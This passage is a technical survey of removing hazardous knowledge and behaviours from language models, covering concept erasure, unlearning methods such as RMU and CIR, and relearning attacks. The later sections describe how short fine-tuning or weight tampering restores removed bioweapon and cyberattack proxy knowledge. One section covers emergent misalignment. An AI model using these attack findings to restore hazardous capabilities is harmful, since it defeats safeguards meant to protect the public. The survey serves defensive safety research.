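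4. Trained models reuse their components, so useful computation usually does need it.

The first three steps come from the mathematics of cuts. They apply to a model if the behaviour is monotone and the loss from removing several parts is at least the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. The last step is a finding about models, and some components are reused much more than others. Each step has exceptions, and a cut that causes little loss must rely on at least one of these exceptions.

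### Harms that a partial cut can reduce

Some harms do damage in proportion to how often a model causes them. If a model that drafts forum replies writes a quarter fewer insults, people read a quarter fewer insults. For a harm like this, a partial cut such as the 12-edge one in GPT-2 Small can be worthwhile even though it leaves many routes open.

A leaked secret is different, because one success is enough. Someone who wants a private address can ask the same question a hundred times and keep the best answer. Most tests of unlearning miss this, because they make the model pick its most probable next token every time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead drew 200 random answers to each question and estimated how much the worst of $k$ answers would reveal. If $c$ of $n$ answers leak the secret, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers leaks it is about

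$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The experiment used a small Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors. The table gives the average leak score for the worst answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Trained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
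| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

When the model answers each question once, LoUK appears to remove most of the knowledge, with only 4.9 percent leaking. With 128 answers per question, 60 percent leaks. If every answer to every question had the same 4.9 percent chance of leaking, over 99 percent would leak, so the leaks must be concentrated in some of the questions.

However, a model that never saw the facts scores 0.622 after 128 answers, so much of this apparent leakage is probably lucky guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that searches for leaking answers during unlearning and trains the model against them. A model trained with RULE scores far below the one that never saw the facts, which suggests that RULE also teaches the model to avoid correct guesses, as an engineer may want when the facts are secret.

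### A second route that costs nothing extra to block

A removal can also look complete but not last. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) removed 18 topics from two models, including Harry Potter and cannabis. Most unlearning methods change the MLP layers, but Suslik and colleagues suspected that some of the knowledge was in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

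In Llama-3.1-8B, an existing method called RMU lowered accuracy on four-choice questions about the topics from 84.4 to 22.8 percent, slightly below guessing. Editing the embeddings as well lowered it only slightly more, to 22.2 percent. After a little further training on text about each topic, accuracy rose to 70 percent with RMU alone but only 47 percent with both edits, which showed that the embeddings were a route the first test could not detect.

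Blocking this extra route raised accuracy on neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels, from 78.0 to 81.6 percent and hardly changed the score on the MMLU exam (62.2 and 62.0 percent). In the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, both scores rose. These results contradict the second step of the argument, which implies that blocking the extra route should make the model less useful. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods which ignore the embeddings have to change the MLP layers more aggressively to compensate. The disjoint-routes floor is only a lower bound, and an engineer who removes too much on one route may do far more damage. Blocking a second route can then reduce the total damage.

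The edits changed the embeddings of only 22 to 174 tokens per topic in Llama. The damage was mostly to words that belong to the topic. After the topic of Valentine's Day was removed, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film.

### One direction, many routes

An engineer can block many routes at once by removing a direction from the residual stream. If $\hat v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in that direction, the edit at each layer is

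$$h \leftarrow h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Suppose that ten early heads each send a harmful signal to a different late head, and all ten signals use the direction $\hat v$. If the graph's components are heads, the signals follow ten disjoint routes, and a full cut needs ten removals. If the components are directions, all ten routes pass through $\hat v$, so a full cut needs only one. Each count is correct for the kind of removal its graph allows, so the number of removals needed depends on how the engineer draws the graph.

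The edit usually has to be made at every layer, because later layers can write the signal back. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) tracked an interaction signal in merged models. After the signal was erased at layer 3 or layer 8, the network rebuilt it almost exactly, with 99 to 100 percent of its original size at the output. The paper concludes that erasure has to come late, when too few layers remain to rebuild the signal. But if the signal is erased only at the end, earlier layers may already have used it to compute something else.

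*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of a language model to stop an unwanted type of response it calls derailing. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers. Removing the one direction therefore prevented most of the derailing, but the cut was still partial. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of derailing, as in the second half, the chance of at least one derailed answer in ten independent attempts is 65 percent.

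### Erasing a concept with linear algebra

Research on linear concept erasure shows most clearly how many directions an engineer has to remove. Each text or word has a vector $x$ and a label, such as whether the word leans male or female. The aim is to edit the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover the label. A linear classifier multiplies each number in $x$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

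Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the label.
2. Remove the direction $w$ from every vector, so that this classifier gives the same output for all of them.

The process stops when no new classifier beats guessing, so the number of rounds seems to measure how many directions carry the concept. On word vectors, 35 rounds lowered a classifier's accuracy at recovering gender from 100 to 49.3 percent, and Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

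That count was too high. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) got comparable protection against linear classifiers with a single projection, which removes the direction of the difference between the two groups' average vectors. For example, suppose the averages differ by 3 on one axis and by 4 on another, and the first classifier uses only the first axis because the second is noisier. Removing the first axis leaves a difference of 4 on the second, which takes another round to remove. Removing the diagonal direction (3, 4) eliminates both differences at once. One removal can therefore block two routes that seem disjoint, because the removed direction can combine both axes.

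*LEACE* (2023) turned this into a theorem. Linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (a class that includes the usual training losses), exactly when every group has the same average vector. For a concept with two values, the smallest edit that achieves this is

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

$\mu$ is the average of all the vectors, $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The fraction measures how far $x$ lies towards one group, and the formula multiplies $\delta$ by this fraction and subtracts the result from $x$. "Smallest" means that no other linear edit with the same guarantee moves the vectors by a smaller average squared distance.

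Erasing a concept with $k$ values requires removing at most $k-1$ directions. LEACE removed 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, a 2018 Google language model. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360 directions, and classifiers could still predict parts of speech better than guessing.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a number in the vector is always 0 when a concept is absent, and is either −1 or 1, equally often, when it is present. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but two ReLU units can compute the number's absolute value and recover the concept perfectly. A transformer's MLP layers are nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't show that the rest of the model can no longer recover the concept.

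In practice, nonlinear classifiers often recover most of the erased information. After the 35 rounds on word vectors, a small neural network still identified gender with 85 percent accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to vectors from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

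Linear erasure does stop nonlinear readers in one case, when the vectors with the concept form a cloud of the same shape as the vectors without it, only shifted by a fixed amount. Removing the shift then makes the two clouds identical. *MUtE* (2026) reports that many concepts in modern language models behave like such shifts. The face attributes evidently don't, so an engineer would have to check each concept.

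Newer methods can prevent nonlinear readers from recovering a concept, but they change more of the vector. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that removing a few dimensions makes a concept much harder to recover, but strong erasure often requires removing a large subspace, which can make the vectors less useful. Past a certain point, removing more dimensions made the vectors considerably less useful and hardly improved the erasure.

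In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) got further by training an encoder to rewrite the vectors until nonlinear classifiers did little better than guessing. The best earlier methods had stopped 8 to 14 percentage points short of that. The loss of usefulness depended on the model. When they erased gender from vectors of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only slightly for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and more for BERT and GPT-2. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to better separation of the two kinds of information in more capable models. However, the encoder was trained with the profession labels, and it produces new vectors for a new classifier, which the original model's later layers might not be able to use. The result is therefore weaker evidence that cuts inside a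 model would cause little loss of usefulness.

The theorem also covers only the layer where the engineer applies the edit. To erase a concept throughout a model, *LEACE* edits the first layer, runs the edited vectors through the next layer, fits a new edit there, and repeats this through the last layer.

### When useful work needs the same direction

Erasing part-of-speech information this way removes only a few directions per layer, but it severely damages the model's predictions. In LLaMA-7B, it raised the loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency would have a loss of 2.90, so the erasure removed nearly half of LLaMA's advantage over that baseline. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

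Parts of speech are an extreme case, since almost every prediction depends on grammar. He and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a linear score for some useful task is on average $d$ points higher when the right answer is yes, and doesn't otherwise depend on the concept. Let

$$\beta=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{concept})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no concept}).$$

The average score then differs by $\beta d$ between inputs with and without the concept. Linear erasure makes this difference zero. If $\beta$ isn't zero, either $d$ is zero, which makes the score useless, or the score treats inputs with and without the concept differently.

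They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The useful task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube. A tube reveals past treatment, often for a collapsed lung, so 88 percent of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others, and $\beta$ is 0.77. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.021, so most of the diagnostic information remained in nonlinear form.

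He and colleagues changed LEACE to erase only what distinguishes images with and without a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This narrower edit did much less damage, and the linear classifier's loss fell from 0.176 to 0.042. Neither edit hid the tube well from someone who already knew the diagnosis, and the narrower one did about as well as LEACE. An engineer who wants to stop a model from explaining how to make a poison could similarly target what separates harmful from harmless chemistry questions and leave alone what separates chemistry from other subjects.

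The engineer can also estimate this loss before the erasure. Some pairs of examples follow the association, such as a collapsed lung with a tube and a healthy lung without one. Under simplifying assumptions about the scores, erasure multiplies the separation between the two examples in such a pair by $1-\beta$. If a classifier ranked 90 percent of these pairs correctly and $\beta$ were 0.5, it would rank 74 percent correctly after the erasure. For the 85 pairs of face attributes, such predictions came within about 0.003 of the measured loss on average. For the X-rays, they somewhat overestimated the loss.

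*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses information theory to show that any method that perfectly erases a concept $A$ from a vector $X$ can preserve at most $H(X\mid A)$, the information in $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. The unavoidable loss is therefore no more than the information in the concept, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no concept. One bit is a tiny part of what a vector holds, but a yes-or-no diagnosis also contains at most one bit, so losing the wrong bit could ruin it.

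### Bottlenecks and reuse

A bottleneck is a component or small set of components that every route passes through, like $m$ in the worked example or the key edges in the animacy study. The fourth step of the argument is that removing a bottleneck usually does a lot of damage to other tasks. The overlap between task circuits supports this for whole heads and MLP layers, but tasks share finer units less, so a bottleneck that can be removed with little damage is more likely among those.

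Bottlenecks can be hard to recognise, because the part with the most readable signal may not be the one the model depends on. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied a model that estimates redshift, a measure of how far away a galaxy is. The model does better when it receives images as well as brightness measurements, and most of that improvement arises in the first of its 12 blocks. The size of a galaxy on the sky was easiest to read from one head in that block, but ablating that head hardly affected the redshift estimates, because other heads carried the same information. When the researchers erased the direction for size from the block's output, size was readable again one layer later. Another head in the block, whose output was hard to interpret, was necessary for most of the improvement from images.

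Training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identifies a bottleneck for this behaviour in a small subspace of the residual stream. To find it, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical responses after being told that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, then compared the activations. The subspaces from four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily. When Nadaf projected the subspace out throughout the training on bad advice, the share of harmful answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

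The same projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. That did no harm here because the data was bad advice, but it could be a serious loss if the data also taught something useful. Three attempts to remove the tendency by editing the weights after training all failed, and in one, about 97 percent of the signal re-formed inside the subspace that Nadaf had cleared. So cutting a subspace that is a bottleneck while a model is learning a behaviour may not be enough to remove the behaviour once the model has learned it.

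### Conditions for a cheap cut

The argument against removing only a few parts is strongest for knowledge that a model stores in several places and for harms that need only one successful attempt, and weakest for a behaviour that depends on a few directions that useful tasks rarely need. Nobody has measured how common such behaviours are. Theory and experiments together support four conditions for a small removal to be enough, and an engineer can test each one for a particular behaviour.

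- The remaining harm must be tolerable. The engineer can draw a few hundred answers to each prompt from the ablated model and use the formula for $k$ answers to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer, with $k$ set to the number of attempts a determined user could make. For knowledge, a model trained without it shows how much guessing alone would achieve.
- Every route must pass through the part to be removed. To test this, the engineer replaces the part's signal with its signal from a matched harmless prompt and checks that the behaviour stops on many different prompts. The reverse swap, which puts the harmful signal into a harmless run, shows whether the part is enough to produce the behaviour by itself. In the astronomy model, only the first block passed both tests. Zero or mean ablation is a useful further check for backups.
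- Later layers must not rebuild the signal. The engineer can train a small neural network on each later layer's vectors to detect the concept. If it succeeds, the signal may have returned, and the engineer should repeat the removal at that layer and measure the behaviour again. A linear classifier isn't enough for this test, and it should never be tested on the same data that the engineer used to fit the removal.
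- Useful tasks must rarely need the part. Before the cut, the engineer can measure $\beta$ between the harmful concept and each useful task on ordinary data. After the cut, the comparison is with removing random parts of the same size. The tasks should include the harmless ones closest to the harm, such as questions about the safe handling of chemicals.

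## Rerouting by an adversary who retrains the model

A removal that meets all four conditions can still fail if someone trains the model further. A person who wants the behaviour back can study the damaged model, try many responses and keep the best one. The follower in an interdiction problem does the same, unlike the later components in self-repair.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of adversary. The first can only send prompts and read the replies, so it must search for inputs that still bring out the behaviour. The second has the weights and a small part of the data that the engineer wanted the model to forget, and can train the model on that data. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has the access needed to train it.

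Interdiction theory closely fits an adversary who searches over inputs, because every prompt has to use the routes that the cut left open. It fits retraining less well, because training can repair a damaged component, strengthen a weak route or build a new one. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Lo and colleagues in which a model that had lost the neurons for a concept quickly relearned it with neurons of similar meaning. A retrained model can also do things that the original couldn't, whereas removals alone never add flow to a network.

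### The nested problem

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights after the engineer's edit and $\varepsilon$ the change that the follower then makes to them. The engineer wants to solve

$$\min_{\theta:\ c(\theta)\le B}\ \ \max_{\varepsilon\in A_T(\theta)}\ H(\theta+\varepsilon).$$

Here $c(\theta)$ is the utility loss, $B$ is the most the engineer will accept, and $H$ scores the harm the final model can do. $A_T(\theta)$ is the set of changes the follower can reach from $\theta$ with a training budget $T$, which could be measured in steps, examples or tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar game but limits the size of the change, $\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho$. This limit is easier to handle mathematically, but some small changes take a lot of training to find, so $\rho$ is only a rough substitute for $T$.

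For a flow network, the max-flow min-cut theorem gives the exact value of the follower's best response. Nobody knows how to compute the best training run, so experimenters try several and report the worst outcome, which may understate the harm. A follower with enough data and computing power could also train almost any capability into a model, so no cut is complete against an unlimited budget. The engineer can still raise the smallest $T$ at which the harm returns. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measure this in training tokens. When they suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, a one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as after data filtering alone.

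The follower's budget can change which cut is best. In the earlier worked example, a budget of 7 was enough to remove $m$ and stop all 10 units of traffic. Now suppose the follower has 5 units of training to use, and that repairing $m$ takes 1 unit while repairing $a$, $b$ or $c$ takes 20. If the engineer removes $m$, the follower repairs it and all 10 units of traffic get through. The engineer's best plan is to remove $a$ and $b$, which uses 4 of the budget and lets 2 units of traffic through. Stopping all traffic despite repairs would require removing $a$, $b$ and $c$, which takes a budget of 10. If 30 units of training could build a new path from the source to the sink, none of these cuts would hold against a follower who had 30 units.

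### How easily training reverses unlearning

By the end of 2024, several groups had shown that unlearning was easy to undo. Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recovery rates in that study exceeded 88 percent. The unlearning method RMU steers a model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an early result in which fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities.

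In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a set of four-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores 25 percent. They attacked 65 versions of the model with five kinds of input search and six kinds of tampering (changing the weights or activations). The table shows the best version from four of the methods.

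| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | After the best input search | After the best tampering | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning runs of at most 16 steps and 128 examples restored more than 30 percentage points for every method that had kept the model useful. A single step on 64 examples restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but it had left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

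Access to the weights also makes a follower stronger. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input searches. An engineer who can't anticipate every prompt could therefore use a short training run as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve.

Other experiments used different data and budgets. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) gives an example where one pass over 20 to 60 forgotten samples made a model resume its harmful answers. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that itself uses two-level optimisation, and reports that the unlearning weakened after one pass over the forgotten facts about invented people. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few forgotten or related samples fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. This conflicts with the earlier result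 from ten unrelated examples, so how much unrelated data helps an attacker probably depends on the details of the unlearning and the attack.

Limited retraining doesn't always restore the knowledge that was removed. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget five topics and then retrained it on two of them. The model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The method's developers ran this test themselves.

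### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Sondej and Yang argue that the failures happen because ordinary unlearning mostly damages representations that harmful and harmless knowledge share. The follower's training data uses those representations too, so training on it repairs them.

Their simplest example is the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting the fact, but also by forgetting what a capital is, or that an answer should follow "is". In a small Llama model, they compared the weight changes for unlearning this sentence with those for other sentences. By this measure, unlearning Paris also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as strongly, but the Russian sentence for the Paris fact only 16 percent as strongly. The update was therefore a poor cut, since it damaged a neighbouring fact and largely missed another route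 to the target fact.

Suppose, for example, that the activations entering a layer are $(3,1,0)$ for the French sentence and $(3,0,1)$ for the Spanish one. The first number represents what the sentences share, and the other two are specific to France and Spain. A standard weight update is the product of a gradient and an activation vector, so an update from the French sentence affects each sentence in proportion to the dot product of its vector with $(3,1,0)$. The dot product is 10 for the French sentence and 9 for the Spanish one, so the update does 90 percent as much damage to the Spanish one. Retraining on the Spanish sentence likewise repairs most of the damage to the French one.

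If the engineer first removes the shared number from the French vector, the update comes from $(0,1,0)$. The dot products are then 1 for France and 0 for Spain. Retraining on Spain repairs nothing in the shared part, because the update did not damage it.

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) applies this idea to real vectors, where nobody knows in advance which directions are shared. It assumes that directions common to many of the training texts are irrelevant to any particular fact.

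1. The engineer runs the hazardous text through the model and records, for each MLP layer that the method edits, the activations going in and the gradients coming back to its output.
2. For each set of vectors, the engineer computes the average and the principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most.
3. The engineer removes the average direction $\hat m$ and the top $k$ components $p_i$ from every vector:

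$$a' = a-(a\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m,\qquad a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i.$$

4. The weight update is the product of the purified activations and gradients. The engineer recomputes the components after each pass through the data, because they drift.

Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. This is almost the opposite of erasing a direction from the residual stream, because it removes the common directions only from the update and leaves them in the model.

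The method also needs a loss that defines what to unlearn. Sondej and Yang use a loss they call MLP breaking, which penalises any overlap between an MLP layer's current output on the hazardous text and its original output. A second loss keeps the residual stream close to its original values on harmless text.

#### The 0.1 percent threshold

Sondej and Yang did 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining, and found that general damage predicted how much knowledge would return. They divided each run at the point where the loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1 percent. Retraining could reverse the unlearning that happened after that point, but it never raised accuracy above its level at that point.

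They chose 0.1 percent by trial and error, as the highest value for which this pattern held, so the exact figure needs testing on new runs. It still helps explain earlier failures, because Deeb and Roger had allowed the loss to rise by 5 percent.

#### Results on hazardous biology

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology questions from WMDP. The model unlearned three short sentences for each question. The follower then retrained it on 80 percent of the facts for 100 passes, and they tested it on the other 20 percent.

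The researchers stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. Under the same limit, no rival method lowered accuracy by more than one point, so they let the loss rise by 3 percent for the rivals. CIR still reduced accuracy after retraining by 80 times as much as the best rival did. The ratio is this large mainly because the rival had so little effect. The model can't have started much above 64 percent on these questions, and guessing gives 25 percent, so CIR could have lowered accuracy by about 40 points at most, which would mean the rival lowered it by half a point.

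Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a similar set-up and give the accuracies themselves.

| Method | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text | Score on MMLU | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0 | 65.1% | 64.0% | not tested |
| NPO | 41.9% | 51.9% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 30.0% | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 1.0% | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
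| MLP breaking | 36.4% | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 0.1% | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |

The last two rows are good evidence for CIR. Both use the same unlearning loss, but adding CIR halved the accuracy after retraining and nearly eliminated the general damage. The result also held in two other models, where retraining raised accuracy from 27.8 to 33.3 percent (Gemma2-9B) and from 26.6 to 35.5 percent (Qwen3-8B).

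Low general damage doesn't guarantee that a removal will last. In the RMU rows, CIR reduced the damage from 30 percent to 1 percent, yet retraining restored the knowledge almost as fully as before. On WMDP's questions about cyberattacks, MLP breaking with CIR caused only 0.1 percent general damage, but retraining still raised accuracy from 20.2 to 37.2 percent.

Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the cyber questions are easy to guess. The correct answer was the longest option in about 11 of the 21 questions on which retraining helped, compared with 1 of the other 7. These samples are very small, and so are the test sets. The biology test set is a fifth of 112 questions, or about 22, so a difference of a few points between two methods means little.

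#### Why shared directions recover first

Xiao and colleagues give a mathematical account of the repair. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the model's activations along direction $k$, which is large for directions that many texts use. After $T$ steps of retraining, the share of the unlearning along that direction that the follower has reversed is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the follower has reversed 95 percent of the change along the first, only 3 percent of the change along the second is gone. Reversing 95 percent of that one takes 100 times as many steps. The derivation treats the model as approximately linear in its weights and assumes that the follower's data has the same main directions as the forgotten data. In their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining often reversed over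 90 percent of the change along the main directions and much less along the others.

They used this to make the unlearning loss ignore the main directions. Adding this change to MLP breaking and CIR lowered accuracy after retraining from 29.7 to 26.4 percent on biology and from 37.2 to 31.6 percent on cyberattacks. They also tested an adversary who uses the original model to target the defence directly. Accuracy on biology then reached 31.8 percent with CIR alone and 28.0 percent with the new loss. This is a useful stress test, although anyone who has the original model already has the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove.

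### Rehearsing the follower's response

MUDMAN, the earlier method from Sondej and colleagues, simulates a follower, whereas CIR does not. During unlearning, MUDMAN periodically copies the model and trains the copy on the unwanted data, as an adversary would. It then works out which weight changes would make the copy forget, and applies them to the original model.

Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that this works because ordinary unlearning only makes harmful circuits dormant. A dormant circuit has no effect on the output, so the gradient can't be used to locate it, much like the dormant backup in the earlier proof. Training the copy reactivates the circuit, and the gradient can then be used to find what is left to remove. They haven't tested this hypothesis directly.

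MUDMAN adds the rule, described earlier, that a weight may change only if the change would also improve performance on ordinary data. It also rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length, because the gradient shrinks late in unlearning, which slows progress.

The experiments used three small models, with 14 million to about one billion parameters. For each method, a program ran hundreds of trials with different settings, and every trial ended with the same amount of retraining. MUDMAN did 40 percent better than TAR, the previous best method, which also simulates an adversary. Most of the gain came from the rule about ordinary data. The comparison used a simplified TAR without its usual first stage, so the full version might have done better.

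On WMDP's biology questions, a model that had never unlearned anything scored 43.5 percent after the same retraining. This is a better baseline than the score of an untouched model, because it includes whatever the retraining teaches. But the follower in these trials retrained on the same collection of biology text that the model had unlearned. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the results whether MUDMAN removes a capability or only makes it harder to recover.

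Simulating the follower also protects only against followers who behave like the simulated one. CIR avoids that problem but relies on an assumption about which directions the follower's data can repair.

### Shared parts are costly to damage and easy to repair

In ordinary interdiction, the drawback of cutting a shared component is losing the useful traffic it carries. When the follower can make repairs, a second drawback is that everyone who wants that traffic back has a reason to repair the component, and training on ordinary data is enough to do it. People would have the same reason to repair a bombed junction that civilian trains also use. The theory therefore predicts that damage to shared parts will disrupt useful computation and be easy to undo.

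Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the first half of this prediction. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using a procedure that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, and then made each model unlearn biology. Under two of three unlearning methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one, for the same rise in loss on biology. Under the third, the advantage was only a factor of 1.3, and the error bars overlapped. The training procedure may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

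General tests can miss damage to harmless knowledge in the same fields as the hazardous material. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on hazardous text and by about 100 on harmless text from the same fields, but left it unchanged on general text.

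The comparison of MLP breaking with and without CIR supports the second half of the prediction. *Beyond Forgetting* reports, more surprisingly, that retraining on hazardous biology also restored knowledge of cyberattacks, and vice versa. Biology text is unlikely to teach a model about cyberattacks, so the unlearning had probably damaged something the model uses for both subjects.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tried to separate the forgotten material from the rest of the model's knowledge during unlearning. When the experimenters took the follower's role and retrained the model on 40 forgotten examples, the separation slowed its recovery but did not prevent it.

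The alternative to cutting shared parts is to cut many specific ones, like $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the worked example. Listing the facts to unlearn may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. CIR took 2.24 seconds per biology fact on one processor, so a million facts would take about 26 days if the time grew in proportion. But Sondej and Yang note that protecting a model across all of biology and cybersecurity would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than they did, and that existing collections of hazardous text consist mostly of harmless material.

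CIR is also less suited to removing tendencies such as deception or power-seeking. A fact about a particular virus uses rare directions, but these tendencies may use directions that appear in many kinds of text. CIR would then protect the directions that the engineer needs to change.

### Restored or taught again

Recovery after retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the model, because the follower may have taught it again. If the knowledge survived, the engineer could try a better cut, but no cut to the old routes would have prevented the recovery if the follower supplied the knowledge.

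Testing the model on facts that the follower left out of the retraining rules out the simplest form of reteaching, but related facts can still improve the model's guesses. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a model that had unlearned biology through gradient ascent scored 69.0 percent after retraining, higher than the original model's 64.0, so some of that score must have come from the retraining or from chance.

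In Che and colleagues' experiment, a follower's budget of one training step on 64 examples was enough to restore more than 25 points for most methods. The examples were extracts from biology papers, and it is hard to see how so few of them could teach the answers to a quarter of a large exam.

A more direct control is a model that never saw the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that if the same harmless training restores the forgotten content in the unlearned model but not in one retrained from scratch without that content, the unlearned model must have kept something. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a capable model to behave just like one that had never had the capability, but it still recovered the capability faster.

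This control can also show when unlearning has worked. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten data and measured how readily they completed an answer from its first few words. Throughout the retraining, one version stayed close to the model that had never seen the data. This is stronger evidence than a low score alone, although it covers only one small training budget.

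Most of the evidence suggests that current methods leave much of the knowledge in place and that short retraining runs mainly restore it. Longer runs do more to teach the model the knowledge anew, and defences against this are still weak. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tried to stop a two-billion-parameter model from acquiring a forbidden capability. After some harmless fine-tuning and ten passes of attack, the defended model scored 5.1 percent on a measure of how much text an adversary could extract, slightly below the 6.5 percent for an undefended model.

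### What the tests can miss

A model can score low on one test after unlearning and still have knowledge that a different test would reveal. Sondej and Yang tried a loss that directly lowered the model's score for the harmful answer. This stopped the model from recalling the answer, but the model could still pick it out in a multiple-choice test.

Tests of a model's output alone can overestimate how much it has forgotten, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing its representations with those of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) found that the more an unlearned model's features differed from the retrained model's, the more its behaviour differed from that model's after partial relearning. Correcting the mismatched features reduced the difference in behaviour, so the mismatch was probably part of the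 cause. However, retraining a large language model from scratch for this comparison is usually too expensive.

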